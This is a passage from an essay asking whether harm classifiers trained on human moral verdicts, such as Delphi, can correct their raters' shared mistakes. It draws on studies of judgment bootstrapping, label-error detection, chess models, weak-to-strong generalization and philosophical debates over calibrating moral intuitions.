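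If the reply is right, Delphi cannot be used to correct people. A survey cannot show that its respondents are mistaken, and if Delphi only predicts what the crowd would say, then any disagreement between Delphi and the crowd is a bad prediction.

Jiang and colleagues mention but do not adopt a more ambitious reading, in which a moral realist could treat verdicts like guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, which come closer to the truth when averaged. This works if the guesses scatter on both sides of the right number. But suppose the jar holds 1,000 marbles and everyone underestimates by about 30% because they can't see the ones in the middle. The average will settle near 700, however many guesses are added. So the objection to averaging does not depend on Talat and colleagues' view that morality lacks a single checkable answer. It would also apply to the ox if the farmers had all misjudged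 its weight in the same direction.

In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that a model built on crowd verdicts is open to the crowd's shared prejudices, and they looked for some in Delphi. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, and did worst on statements about poor and homeless people. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the figure fell to 0.2%. Many of the original failures may therefore have been accurate reports of an unjust world. The rest look more like prejudice. The standard for this test was the Declaration, an older human verdict, rather than the verdicts in the Norm Bank. The Declaration can correct an inconsistency in the raters' views only if they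 accept it.

### What a model has read before it sees a label

Delphi and nearly every classifier since have had a source of information about harm besides their labels, though the argument so far has treated the labels as the only one. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from an enormous quantity of text. That text includes memoirs by people whose teachers caned them, medical case reports, court testimony, and posts by people who stopped sleeping after months of online abuse. Somebody who writes "I was afraid to go to school for a year" does so because of what happened, not because a rater has called it harmful, so the harm can affect the model without going through the labels.

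This is the best reply to the objection that a model is unlike mercury. It doesn't require the model to have feelings or a special moral sense. A historian who was never caned can learn from pupils' letters that the schoolmasters were wrong, and a model with access to the same letters might learn it too.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining, as developers call this earlier stage, contributes a good deal. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on a thousandth of the Norm Bank, or about 1,700 judgments, compared with 93.2% after training on all of it. So few examples could not have taught it what a funeral or a stolen car is. Delphi also called greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek normal in France and rude in Vietnam, a distinction that Jiang and colleagues did not expect from the American verdicts, though it failed on Qatar and on eating with the left hand in India. *Moral Orientation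 and Calibration* (Chun, 2026) compared 40 language models with human raters of hate speech. In people, knowing which concerns matter was closely linked to reacting as strongly as other people do, and this link was weaker in the models. Chun's explanation is that models learn moral concepts in pretraining and the strength of their reactions in later tuning, but the study is observational and Chun presents this as a hypothesis to test.

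None of this shows that models learned about *harm* from testimony. Delphi's facts about kissing concern what other people find rude, so they replace one population's verdicts with another's. On many subjects, the text also contains far more opinion than testimony, and the people with the most to report may have had the least chance to publish. If a model were trained on every book in print in 1850, its training data would include many schoolmasters' views on caning but few pupils' accounts of it.

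Separate models are not independent sources of evidence either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models used as judges share pretraining data and later training methods, so a consensus among them overstates the evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and finds that both tend to go wrong on the same cases. The two kinds agree with each other more than they agree with the human labels. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading, and conventions that the raters followed but never wrote down, and the data are not enough to separate them. The models would agree in this way if they shared a bias, but also if they had all noticed something that the raters missed.

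Even if the information is there, training on verdicts doesn't reward the model for using it to contradict them. Relying on testimony lowers the penalty when it helps predict the label and raises it when it points the other way, so the model learns to disregard testimony that conflicts with the verdicts. The pretraining route is therefore strongest where labels are scarce, or where a developer gives a general-purpose model a definition of harm and no labels. An experiment could test the role of testimony by removing accounts of a particular harm from the pretraining text, keeping the opinions about it, and checking whether the model's verdicts change. If they didn't, the testimony probably had little influence on them. Evidence of how an act affects people would be a more direct route, which a later section discusses.

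### A correction that counts as a mistake

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test comments, and the raters' labels are wrong about 50 of them because those comments do a kind of harm that most raters miss. A classifier that copies the raters perfectly will score 100%, while one that judges every comment correctly will score 95%. The developer will choose the first and can't tell from the scores that the second is better.

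Chun's more detailed method separates models that attend to the wrong concerns from models that attend to the right ones but react too strongly or too weakly. It too uses the raters' reactions to define which concerns are right. A model that reacted to a harm the raters had ignored would therefore count as attending to the wrong concern, and if its reactions were otherwise of normal strength, Chun's method could label it "confidently wrong". Chun states that the raters are not a universal moral standard.

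The problem can carry over from testing into the next round of training. To reduce Delphi's prejudices, Jiang and colleagues took 78,131 queries from its public site, showed crowd workers Delphi's answers, and asked them to correct any they considered wrong. Training on the results cut failures on the human rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. But if any of Delphi's answers had been right where the workers were mistaken, the workers would have changed those too, and the new version would have learned not to give them.

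Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid that checks Delphi's answers against ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It scored 3.7% higher than Delphi alone on provocative queries like the one about genocide, and 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. Most of the loss was probably real error, since a few blunt rules will often give wrong answers in everyday situations. But the Norm Bank score measures agreement with the crowd, so even rules that overrode the crowd only when it was wrong would have lowered it.

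Some tests are more forgiving, because a person may accept an answer she would not have given herself. Delphi's headline figure of 92.8% appears to be the average of two scores, 91.2% and 94.3%, from a test in which three crowd workers judged whether each answer was plausible and the majority verdict counted. On a test like this, a model can get credit for catching a slip or an inconsistency, and the next section looks at cases in which models have judged better than people by similar measures. A model could not have got credit for correcting the schoolmasters of 1850, who would have read that caning harms a slow pupil and marked the answer implausible.

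## Has a model trained on human judgments ever judged better than the people?

Models have diagnosed patients and chosen chess moves better than the people they learned from, and they have helped people find wrong labels in datasets. In each case somebody had a standard for deciding who was right, such as a hospital diagnosis or the result of a game. The developer of a harm classifier may have only more human verdicts to check it against, so the question for each result is whether anyone could have recognised the better judge without that standard.

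### A formula for every clinician

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg used those diagnoses as the standard.

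For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. The resulting formulas still matched the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did, with an average correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.28, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When Goldberg fitted each formula to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the formulas were still more accurate than their psychologists.

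The formulas had the advantage of consistency. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, but a formula always gives the same answer. An equation from earlier research separates this unreliability from skill. Let $r_a$ be the psychologist's correlation with the diagnoses, $r_m$ the formula's, and $R_s$ the correlation between the formula and the psychologist's ratings. Then

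$$r_a = r_m R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

where $R_e$ is the correlation that the best possible weighted sum would reach. $C$ is positive if the psychologist's departures from the formula pick up something real that a weighted sum misses. On average $r_m$ was 0.31 and $R_s$ was 0.77, so the first term is about 0.24. The second term added a little under 0.05. The psychologists did have some skill that the formulas lacked, but their inconsistency cost them more.

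Goldberg could have calculated $R_s$ from the ratings alone, but he needed the diagnoses to find $C$. A formula can also do worse than the judgments it was fitted to. When he averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, the average scored 0.35 and a formula fitted to it scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more, and it still lost some of the raters' skill.

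Weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves would have reached 0.46. Averaging the psychologists evens out their individual quirks, so most of the gap between 0.33 and 0.46 must come from weighting errors they shared. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that a model of judges will reproduce any misconceptions the judges have in common.

The diagnoses were also human judgments, and some may not have been independent of the test. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups of patients as "uncontaminated", presumably because the MMPI had played no part in those diagnoses. The typical formula won by 0.02 and 0.10 in two of these groups, and lost by 0.07 in the largest. Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961) that avoids this problem, because the right answers came from a rule the experimenters had made up. After long training on 180 combinations of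 size, shape and colour, one person's answers correlated 0.84 with the right ones. A weighted sum fitted to that person's answers correlated 0.89, even though the rule was not itself a weighted sum.

Later research found the same effect in many fields. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, including forecasts of share prices, exam results and violence on hospital wards. Formulas fitted to people's judgments beat the people themselves in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was larger for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03, with a margin of error that includes zero). In one study, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and their ratings predicted how long the patients lived about as well as the formulas fitted to those ratings did.

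The gain was 0.08 on tasks scored against an objective outcome and 0.03 on tasks scored against someone's subjective judgment. Only four tasks were subjective, so the difference may mean little, but harm verdicts would usually belong in the subjective group.

### Finding wrong labels

A model can also help people find mistakes in the labels it learned from. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. They flagged an example if a model that had not trained on its label gave that label a suspiciously low probability. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

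On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The share ranged from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips. From this, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in an average test set were wrong.

The models weren't necessarily better judges than the labellers. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, workers reviewed 5,440 flagged images. They kept the original label on 2,524 and rejected it on 2,916, but a majority preferred the model's label on only 1,428. On the other images where they rejected the original label, they thought that both labels fitted or neither did, or they couldn't agree. They therefore chose the original label more often than the model's. The model was more useful for choosing which images to check. Experts who spent about a minute on each image found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of a random sample of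 the rest.

Some models had also learned the labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on only the images whose labels had an agreed correction. NASNet, a large model, came first when they used the original labels and 29th when they used the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The method may have exaggerated the change, since ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, flagged the suspect labels. Still, NASNet could hardly have matched so many wrong labels unless the mistakes followed a pattern.

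Checking labels a second time works well for photographs because people who take more care can usually see what is in them. A second check for toxicity is another verdict of the same kind, so it can catch a careless mistake but not an error that the second group of workers shares.

Using other models for the second look would bring back the problem of errors that models share. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) reports that picking the model with the best F1 score did not reliably reduce such bias.

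More verdicts are the right standard for one task, estimating what a particular group thinks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) examines when language models might do this better than human raters. It separates errors in understanding the range of views in the group from errors in turning that understanding into a number. A model that has read thousands of posts by members of a group might understand their views better than an outsider does, and a developer could check by asking the members. Such a model could correct outsiders like those in *ModelCitizens*, who missed harms that members saw, but it would not help if the members themselves were wrong.

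### A network trained on moral choices

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, has collected about 40 million decisions from people about whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot save everyone. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) trained a neural network on some of the 15 million decisions that involved two groups of pedestrians. They wanted to find faults in psychological theories by using the network's predictions instead of the raw choices.

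Their starting theory gave each type of character a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. Researchers usually improve such a theory by looking at the cases where it is furthest from the data. Let $y$ be the recorded share of people who chose one side, $f$ the share who really would choose it, $g$ the theory's prediction and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in the data. Then

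$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

With millions of different dilemmas, the largest gaps mostly reflect noise. Using the network's prediction in place of $y$ replaces the term $\sigma^2$ with terms that depend on the network's errors, which shrink as it trains on more data. With enough data, the network's prediction is a better estimate of $f$ than the choices people made in a given dilemma.

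The gap between theory and data was largest for a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants let it kill the people. The theory had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues then found 44 other dilemmas that set similar people against the same number of pets. In each, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants had chosen to kill the people.

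The odd result, which they describe as noise, is too far off to be ordinary random error. If the true share were 17%, samples of 649 people would typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points, and this one is off by more than 80. A recording error seems more likely. Either way, they could find the mistake within the dataset by comparing one dilemma with others like it.

Agrawal and colleagues used the network to add new rules to their theory, such as a general preference for humans over animals. The revised theory predicted 76.8% of individual choices, up from 75.6%, which matched the network's accuracy. They then tested some of the new patterns on fresh participants. One was that when people choose between saving a human and a dog from the car, they are less willing to save the human if that person is a criminal. The experiment confirmed this, with rescue rates 11 to 28% lower for criminals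 than for other humans.

The network showed what people choose more accurately than the raw data did. Further choices were a fair test of that, but not of whether people choose well. If it is a mistake to value a criminal's life less, the network had learned that mistake accurately, and the new experiment showed that people make it.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

In chess the rules decide who wins. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online games between players rated up to a chosen limit. The models learned to predict the next move and got no information about which moves were good. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500.

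The models outplayed the people they learned from only when Zhang and colleagues turned down the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model makes each move about as often as the players would. Near 0, it always makes the move it predicts is most common. Suppose weak players find the winning move 40% of the time, and each of their many mistakes is much rarer. The model will play the winning move every time. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake, the model will make it every time, just as a majority vote among raters repeats an error that most of them share.

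Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, and in some the improvement was over five percentage points. These are probably positions where many players blunder, each in a different way.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players make less varied mistakes, and they found that moves in common positions were less varied in that dataset. But three models are weak evidence, and the other two both stopped near 1500, which may simply be about as well as a model of this size can play. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model has ideas a human expert couldn't have had.

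### One weak teacher

Chess players make different mistakes, so a model can play them off against one another. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried something harder at OpenAI, with a single weak teacher. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on the result. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could have done, and calculated

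$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

In one experiment, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A student model trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and a version trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student therefore gained 7.6 points over its teacher out of a possible 18.3, or about 42%.

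On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. With the smallest teacher it recovered about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers. On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the closest of these tasks to judging harm, students usually recovered only about 10%.

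A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a good deal in pretraining, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, but students also learned to copy those mistakes as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying that moment required correct labels.

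Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of mistake. When they flipped labels at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they built the teacher so that the student could imitate it perfectly, the student barely improved on it. When they added random flips to the labels of an easily imitated teacher, the student removed the random errors but kept the teacher's other errors, so its accuracy returned to roughly the teacher's original level and stayed there.

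In the main experiments, GPT-4 overcame systematic mistakes made by its teacher, GPT-2. This is the best evidence so far that a model can correct something like a shared error. But GPT-4 had been pretrained on a vast amount of text by people who don't make GPT-2's mistakes, so the corrections may have come from human judgment. A harm classifier is trained on people's verdicts, and its pretraining text comes largely from people with the same blind spots. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference and expect future models to be especially good at imitating human errors. The image experiment is less open to this objection because its student model had learned from unlabelled photographs.

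### When students copy the mistakes

Research since then has looked for the conditions under which a student improves on its teacher. One influential result, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses, is that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - (\text{disagreement} - \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is small in favourable cases. On this account, the more a student disagrees with its teacher after training, the more it has improved. That would be very good news for anyone who wants a classifier to correct its raters, but such results typically assume that the student is capable of representing the true answer.

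Other explanations concern what stops the student from copying the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists a larger student, stronger limits on how closely it may fit the labels, and ending training early. It then studies another factor, the number of examples the teacher labels. The student's gain varies enormously, even in simple networks. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find cases in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, and others in which it doesn't improve at all.

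Raters often know some groups better than others, and a teacher, meaning a model whose labels are used to train a student model, can have the same weakness. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, give the example of a teacher that has seen few cows on sand and may go by the background, since cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts. In their theory, a student with enough examples always improves on the teacher if unusual cases are as common in the examples the teacher labels as in the teacher's own training data. If the proportions differ, the gain shrinks and can disappear, even with unlimited examples. They got better results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. Their theory assumes that the teacher learned from labels that were correct apart from random noise, so it applies to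 raters who have seen too little of a group, but not to raters who are prejudiced against it.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to prejudice. The researchers corrupted some of the labels used to train a small model to choose the less harmful of two answers. The more labels they corrupted, the more often it preferred the harmful one. A model 14 times as large then learned from the small model's choices and picked up the bias.

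A student model may be able to learn which of its teachers are most reliable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a student that learned how much weight to give several weak teachers usually gave the most to the best one, without any information about their accuracy. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate network to predict which of a teacher's labels are correct from the teacher's internal activity. That network would normally need training examples whose correct labels are already known.

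### Could the labels alone have shown it?

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that this cannot work in general. In its example, each text has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. A teacher scores the texts as $2u+z+v$. The student cannot represent $v$, so it learns $2u+z$.

Suppose the correct score is $\tfrac12u+v$. The teacher's average squared error is then 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, because the student has lost $v$, which the teacher had right. Now suppose the correct score is $-\tfrac12u-v$. The teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, because the teacher had the wrong sign on $v$ and the student has lost that mistake. The texts and both sets of scores are identical in the two cases, so a developer who has only these can't tell whether the student is better or worse than the teacher.

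Adding more teachers does not remove the problem, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but not what error they share. Li and Cai's proofs cover simple students whose output depends linearly on the labels, but the ambiguity would remain with a more complicated student. The proofs also show that the missing information is limited and that a modest number of correct labels can supply it.

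The table sorts the main results by the kind of correction involved.

| Study | What decided who was right | What the model corrected | Could the training labels alone have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | Hospital diagnoses | Inconsistency within each judge | No. They show the inconsistency, but not whether the judge's departures from the formula were useful |
| Northcutt and colleagues | A second look by five people | Mostly slips | No, but more labels of the same kind could |
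| Agrawal and colleagues | Similar dilemmas and new participants | Faulty records of what people chose | Yes, because the aim was to predict choices |
| Zhang and colleagues | Games against a chess program | Slips by individual players | No. They show which moves are common, but not which ones win |
| Burns and colleagues | Correct labels kept from the student | Random and some systematic errors of one teacher | No |

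A harm classifier could plausibly match the first four results. It could apply its raters' standards more consistently than they do, and catch labels that most of them would withdraw on a second look. Only the experiments by Burns and colleagues involve anything like a shared error, and the researchers already knew the right answers. None of these studies shows a model correcting a moral mistake that people in general were making.

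Forecasting provides an example of people and models sharing an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of question. On questions from before the release of ChatGPT, the biases had a correlation of 0.87, which the paper attributes to the models having learned from the same news and public debate as the forecasters. Some of the correlation could also come from events that would have surprised anyone, and on later questions it was −0.28. A forecaster who consulted such a model would often have received an answer like her own, and might have become more confident in a mistake. The researchers could measure both sets of biases because the outcomes were known by then.

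## Can clear moral cases do the work of fixed points?

Burns and colleagues could show that GPT-4 had corrected its teacher's errors because they had held back the correct labels. Nobody has a full set of correct labels for harm, but a developer might think she has part of one. Almost everyone agrees that torturing somebody for amusement is harmful and that thanking a neighbour is not. She could collect a few thousand such cases as fixed points, check that the classifier gets them all right, and then trust it on cases that people disagree about or that nobody has considered.

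Some moral philosophers rely on clear cases much as thermometer makers relied on melting ice and steam. As Ronzoni and Valentini describe them, moral intuitionists hold that we know without needing to reflect that torturing babies for fun is wrong, and that this belief needs no further justification.

Fixing the two ends of a scale does not determine the values between them, as with ice and steam on the thermometer. A classifier that scores torture at 1 and thanking someone at 0 might score a cruel joke at 0.2 or 0.7. The developer may not need the exact score if she only wants to know which of two acts is worse, but she still needs a reason to think that a classifier that is right about torture will be right about jokes.

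### Cummins's answer key

The best-known objection to this kind of plan comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (1998), Cummins compares the way philosophers test theories against intuitions about described cases with the way scientists adjust theories to fit observations. But scientists can calibrate their instruments by finding out how far an instrument is wrong and allowing for it. When critics suspected that Galileo's telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the moon, he could point it at something whose size, shape and distance people already knew.

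Cummins thought that nobody could do this for philosophical intuition. It would take a test key, a set of answers to compare the intuitions with, and Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out the four conditions that Cummins placed on one:

- It gives access to whatever the intuitions are about.
- It does not come from intuition.
- It does not come from any other source that itself needs calibrating. The intuitions of experts are therefore no use.
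- It is not limited to cases on which everyone already agrees.

A key made of clear moral cases fails at least two of these conditions, because it consists of intuitions and everyone already agrees on them.

Cummins thought that only a complete theory of the subject could supply a proper key. Philosophers who lack such a theory can't calibrate their intuitions and shouldn't trust them, while those who have one can work out every answer from it. He concluded that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed". A developer who had a complete theory of harm could check her classifier against it, but she would then be using the theory to correct the raters, and the classifier would add nothing to the correction.

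The dilemma is less troubling for instruments used to discover facts. Physicists have an excellent theory of temperature but still need thermometers, because they can't work out from the theory alone how hot a particular bath is. In a philosopher's imaginary case, the description already includes all the facts that matter. Real comments fall between the two. A moderator couldn't work out from a complete theory of harm whether "you idiot" was a joke between friends, and a classifier given the rest of the conversation might help.

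### Eye tests

Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail Cummins's conditions too. In an ordinary eye test, a specialist uses her own eyes to judge whether a patient has read a chart correctly. If someone has tested her eyes, that person also relied on eyesight, and the chain ends with eyes that nobody has tested. Even Galileo's critics knew the size and shape of objects on earth mainly by looking at them. Since people do calibrate eyesight, Irikefe concludes that Cummins's conditions are too strict.

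The history of the thermometer supports Irikefe on this point. A rule against sources that need calibrating would have stopped Joule and Thomson from checking gas thermometers with ordinary ones.

But eyesight has an advantage that moral intuition may lack, as the philosopher Brian Weatherson pointed out. Sight, touch and hearing can check one another, as when a stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. Intuitions don't seem to divide into kinds that could do the same. Irikefe answers that nobody has calibrated touch either, so using it to check sight is like using an uncalibrated mercury thermometer to check a platinum one. But experimenters learned a great deal from such comparisons, because the two instruments could have disagreed. Irikefe also points out that scientists need their eyes to read any instrument. However, someone who can't judge the height of a mountain on the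 moon by eye can still read a number off a dial.

Cummins's condition about agreed cases matters less for a classifier than for a person. He reasoned that a test is pointless if everyone, including the person taking it, already agrees on the answers. A classifier is not one of the people who agreed, so a test of clear cases can still reveal its mistakes. Such a test would have caught Delphi's mistake about genocide, for example. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a classifier could get every clear case right whether it had corrected its raters' shared errors about hard cases or copied them all.

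The remaining condition is that the key must not come from intuition. Clear cases are human verdicts, so the developer has to assume that people are right about them even if they are often wrong elsewhere. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument would rule out this assumption. He held that moral beliefs in general have a high error rate, so every one of them needs confirmation. Hermann (2017) criticises this argument, and it does seem hasty. People who misjudged the temperature of well water by touch could still tell, without a thermoscope, that August is warmer than January.

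Quick agreement isn't enough to make a case clear, however. *Linguistic Intuition and Calibration* (Maynes, 2012) discusses the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have." Most people find it acceptable at first, but it makes no sense, because "more people" needs another group of people to be compared with and "I have" doesn't supply one. Readers can discover this just by looking again, so a developer should at least choose anchors that people still agree on after a second look.

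Maynes argues that linguists can calibrate their intuitions, partly because they study the speaker's own command of the language, which helps produce the speaker's verdicts. A developer who only wanted to describe her raters' sense of harm would be in a similar position. She could treat a strange verdict as evidence about how raters think, as psychologists do when people misjudge the lengths of two lines in an optical illusion. But psychologists can measure the lines, which is how they know that people are misjudging them.

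### From known cases to unknown ones

In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues think that Cummins overlooked a less demanding method, which they call extrapolative calibration. It needs a partial certified basis, which is a set of cases within the subject where people already know the answers, and a theory of the instrument, which explains how it works and gives a reason to expect it to work elsewhere too. Neither is enough alone. As Maynes points out, someone who had checked a telescope on nearby objects could still wonder whether the atmosphere distorts the view of the moon. Knowing how lenses and light behave helps to answer that. Wedgwood had known points for his clay pieces but no good theory of how clay shrinks, and his estimates of metals' melting points were far too high.

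Weinberg and colleagues looked for a suitable basis among several kinds of intuition and found two problems. People may well be reliable about ordinary, easy cases, but no theory explains why they should also be reliable about the strange cases that philosophers invent. There are theories that would extend to strange cases for clear and forceful intuitions, careful reflection and expert judgment, but nobody has established that these intuitions are right. They concluded that no good option was available yet, but left open that one might be found.

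Irikefe thinks there is one already. He starts from ordinary cases, such as recognising that an act was cruel. He takes his theory of the instrument from several philosophers who argue that people judge imaginary cases with the same abilities they use every day. This should work best for what he calls mundane cases, which could easily happen in the world as it is. Having your body copied by a teleporter is not mundane in this sense, but winning a lottery is, because although it is very unlikely, it only takes a few balls falling differently.

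One of his examples is about knowledge. A man calls a hospital because his wife hasn't come home, and hears that a patient with her name is there. The patient is another woman, but his wife is also in hospital, after a heart attack. In a study covering 23 countries and 17 languages, roughly 70 to 90% of people said the man doesn't know that his wife is in hospital, and most philosophers agree. An earlier study had reported that answers to cases like this vary between cultures, but later studies didn't find the difference.

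He also discusses a case about what a name refers to. Several studies had found that East Asian participants judged it differently from Western ones. When researchers replaced an ambiguous phrase in the Japanese version, the share giving the usual Western answer rose from 30.6% to 50%, close to the 56.5% in the original Western sample. Some of the apparent disagreement about the case came from differences in how people had read the question.

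These results show that some intuitions are stable, but not that they are correct. Sagredo's three thermoscopes agreed with one another even though the weather distorted all their readings. Irikefe might answer that people in 23 countries can hardly be wrong about what counts as knowledge, since it is their concept. That may be true, but if the same were true of harm, people would have no shared errors for a classifier to correct.

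Another philosopher, Avner Baz, questions whether verdicts on described cases are connected to the world. Somebody who misjudges a real situation can suffer for it, whereas a philosopher who misjudges an imaginary one risks only disagreeing with other philosophers. Raters are in much the same position, since nothing happens to them if they misjudge a stranger's comment. Irikefe replies that having something at stake can make people judge worse. When shown photographs of two inauguration crowds, 15% of Trump voters said that the half-empty one had more people in it, compared with 3% of people who hadn't voted. He also cites a study in which people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in imaginary dilemmas were more lenient about business misconduct. The correlation was weak (0.25), and the study links verdicts on descriptions only to other verdicts on descriptions,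 because the misconduct was also just described to them, for instance as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year.

### A classifier anchored on cruelty

Suppose a developer anchors her classifier on beatings, burnings and starvation at one end of the scale, and on harmless everyday acts at the other. She then uses it to rate a new case, in which a company has programmed a chatbot companion to plead with lonely users whenever they try to log off. No one touches or insults the users, and they signed up willingly. After a year, some of them sleep badly and have stopped seeing their friends.

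The trouble can be shown with a classifier that uses only two facts about each case. Let $b$ be 1 if somebody suffers a bodily injury and 0 otherwise, and let $l$ be 1 if somebody loses something that matters to them, including their health. The score is

$$s = wb + (1-w)l$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the classifier learns. In every case of cruelty among the anchors, $b$ and $l$ are both 1, so the score is 1 whatever $w$ is. In every harmless case both are 0, so the score is 0. The classifier gets all the anchors right with any weight. For the chatbot, $b$ is 0 and $l$ is 1, so the score is $1-w$, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

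One well-chosen anchor would settle $w$, whereas another ten thousand examples of beatings would not. If somebody cheats a widow out of her savings, $b$ is 0 and $l$ is 1, and nearly everyone calls it harmful. To score it at 1, the classifier has to set $w$ to 0. Real models use far more than two features, so the developer needs many anchors like this, in which one feature is present without another that usually accompanies it. A successful operation injures the body but leaves the patient better off, and poisoning a sleeping man harms him without causing pain. A developer who picks only the most shocking cases will probably miss these.

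Irikefe's test doesn't settle the chatbot case. The case is mundane, since any company could write such a program tomorrow, but people's ordinary sense of harm may still not be able to handle it. Peter Singer gives a reason to expect trouble, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Most people find it worse to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills him. Singer suggests that our emotional responses evolved when people could only kill one another at close quarters. If he is right, people's verdicts exaggerate the difference between hands-on harm and harm at a distance, and a classifier anchored on physical cruelty may exaggerate it too. This rough theory of the instrument counts against extending the classifier to chatbots, but it is disputed, and it explains the verdicts without showing which of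 them is right.

To tell whether the classifier has left the range in which she tested it, the developer can first check whether any anchor combines the features of the new case. If every harmful anchor involves force or hostile words, the chatbot case is outside the range. This is harder to check than whether a kiln is hotter than the last calibrated mark, because descriptions of acts can differ in countless ways, not just along a single scale as temperatures do.

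She can also train several copies of the classifier from different starting numbers. If they all get the anchors right but score the chatbot at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the anchors have not determined the answer. Agreement between the copies is less informative because they could all share the same error, just as every mercury thermometer in Siberia would have frozen along with Gmelin's.

A better test is to vary the new case itself. One version of the chatbot pleads once a year, and another pleads for an hour every night. Nearly everyone can say which is worse without knowing how bad either is. If the score for the second version is about the same or lower, the classifier is not responding to what matters in this kind of case. If the score changes a good deal when the developer only adds the word "brutal", the classifier is probably responding to vocabulary. People's reactions also depend on wording.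 Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free* that even if moral verdicts stay fairly stable across different wordings, the effect of wording on the strength of those verdicts still matters. So it is safer to use anchors for the order of cases than for exact scores.

A score near 0 or 1 is not evidence that the classifier is within its range, because a model can give extreme scores to cases unlike any in its training data. A classifier could also pass all of these checks and still be wrong about the chatbot if the people who labelled the anchors shared a relevant error.

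### When an anchor moves

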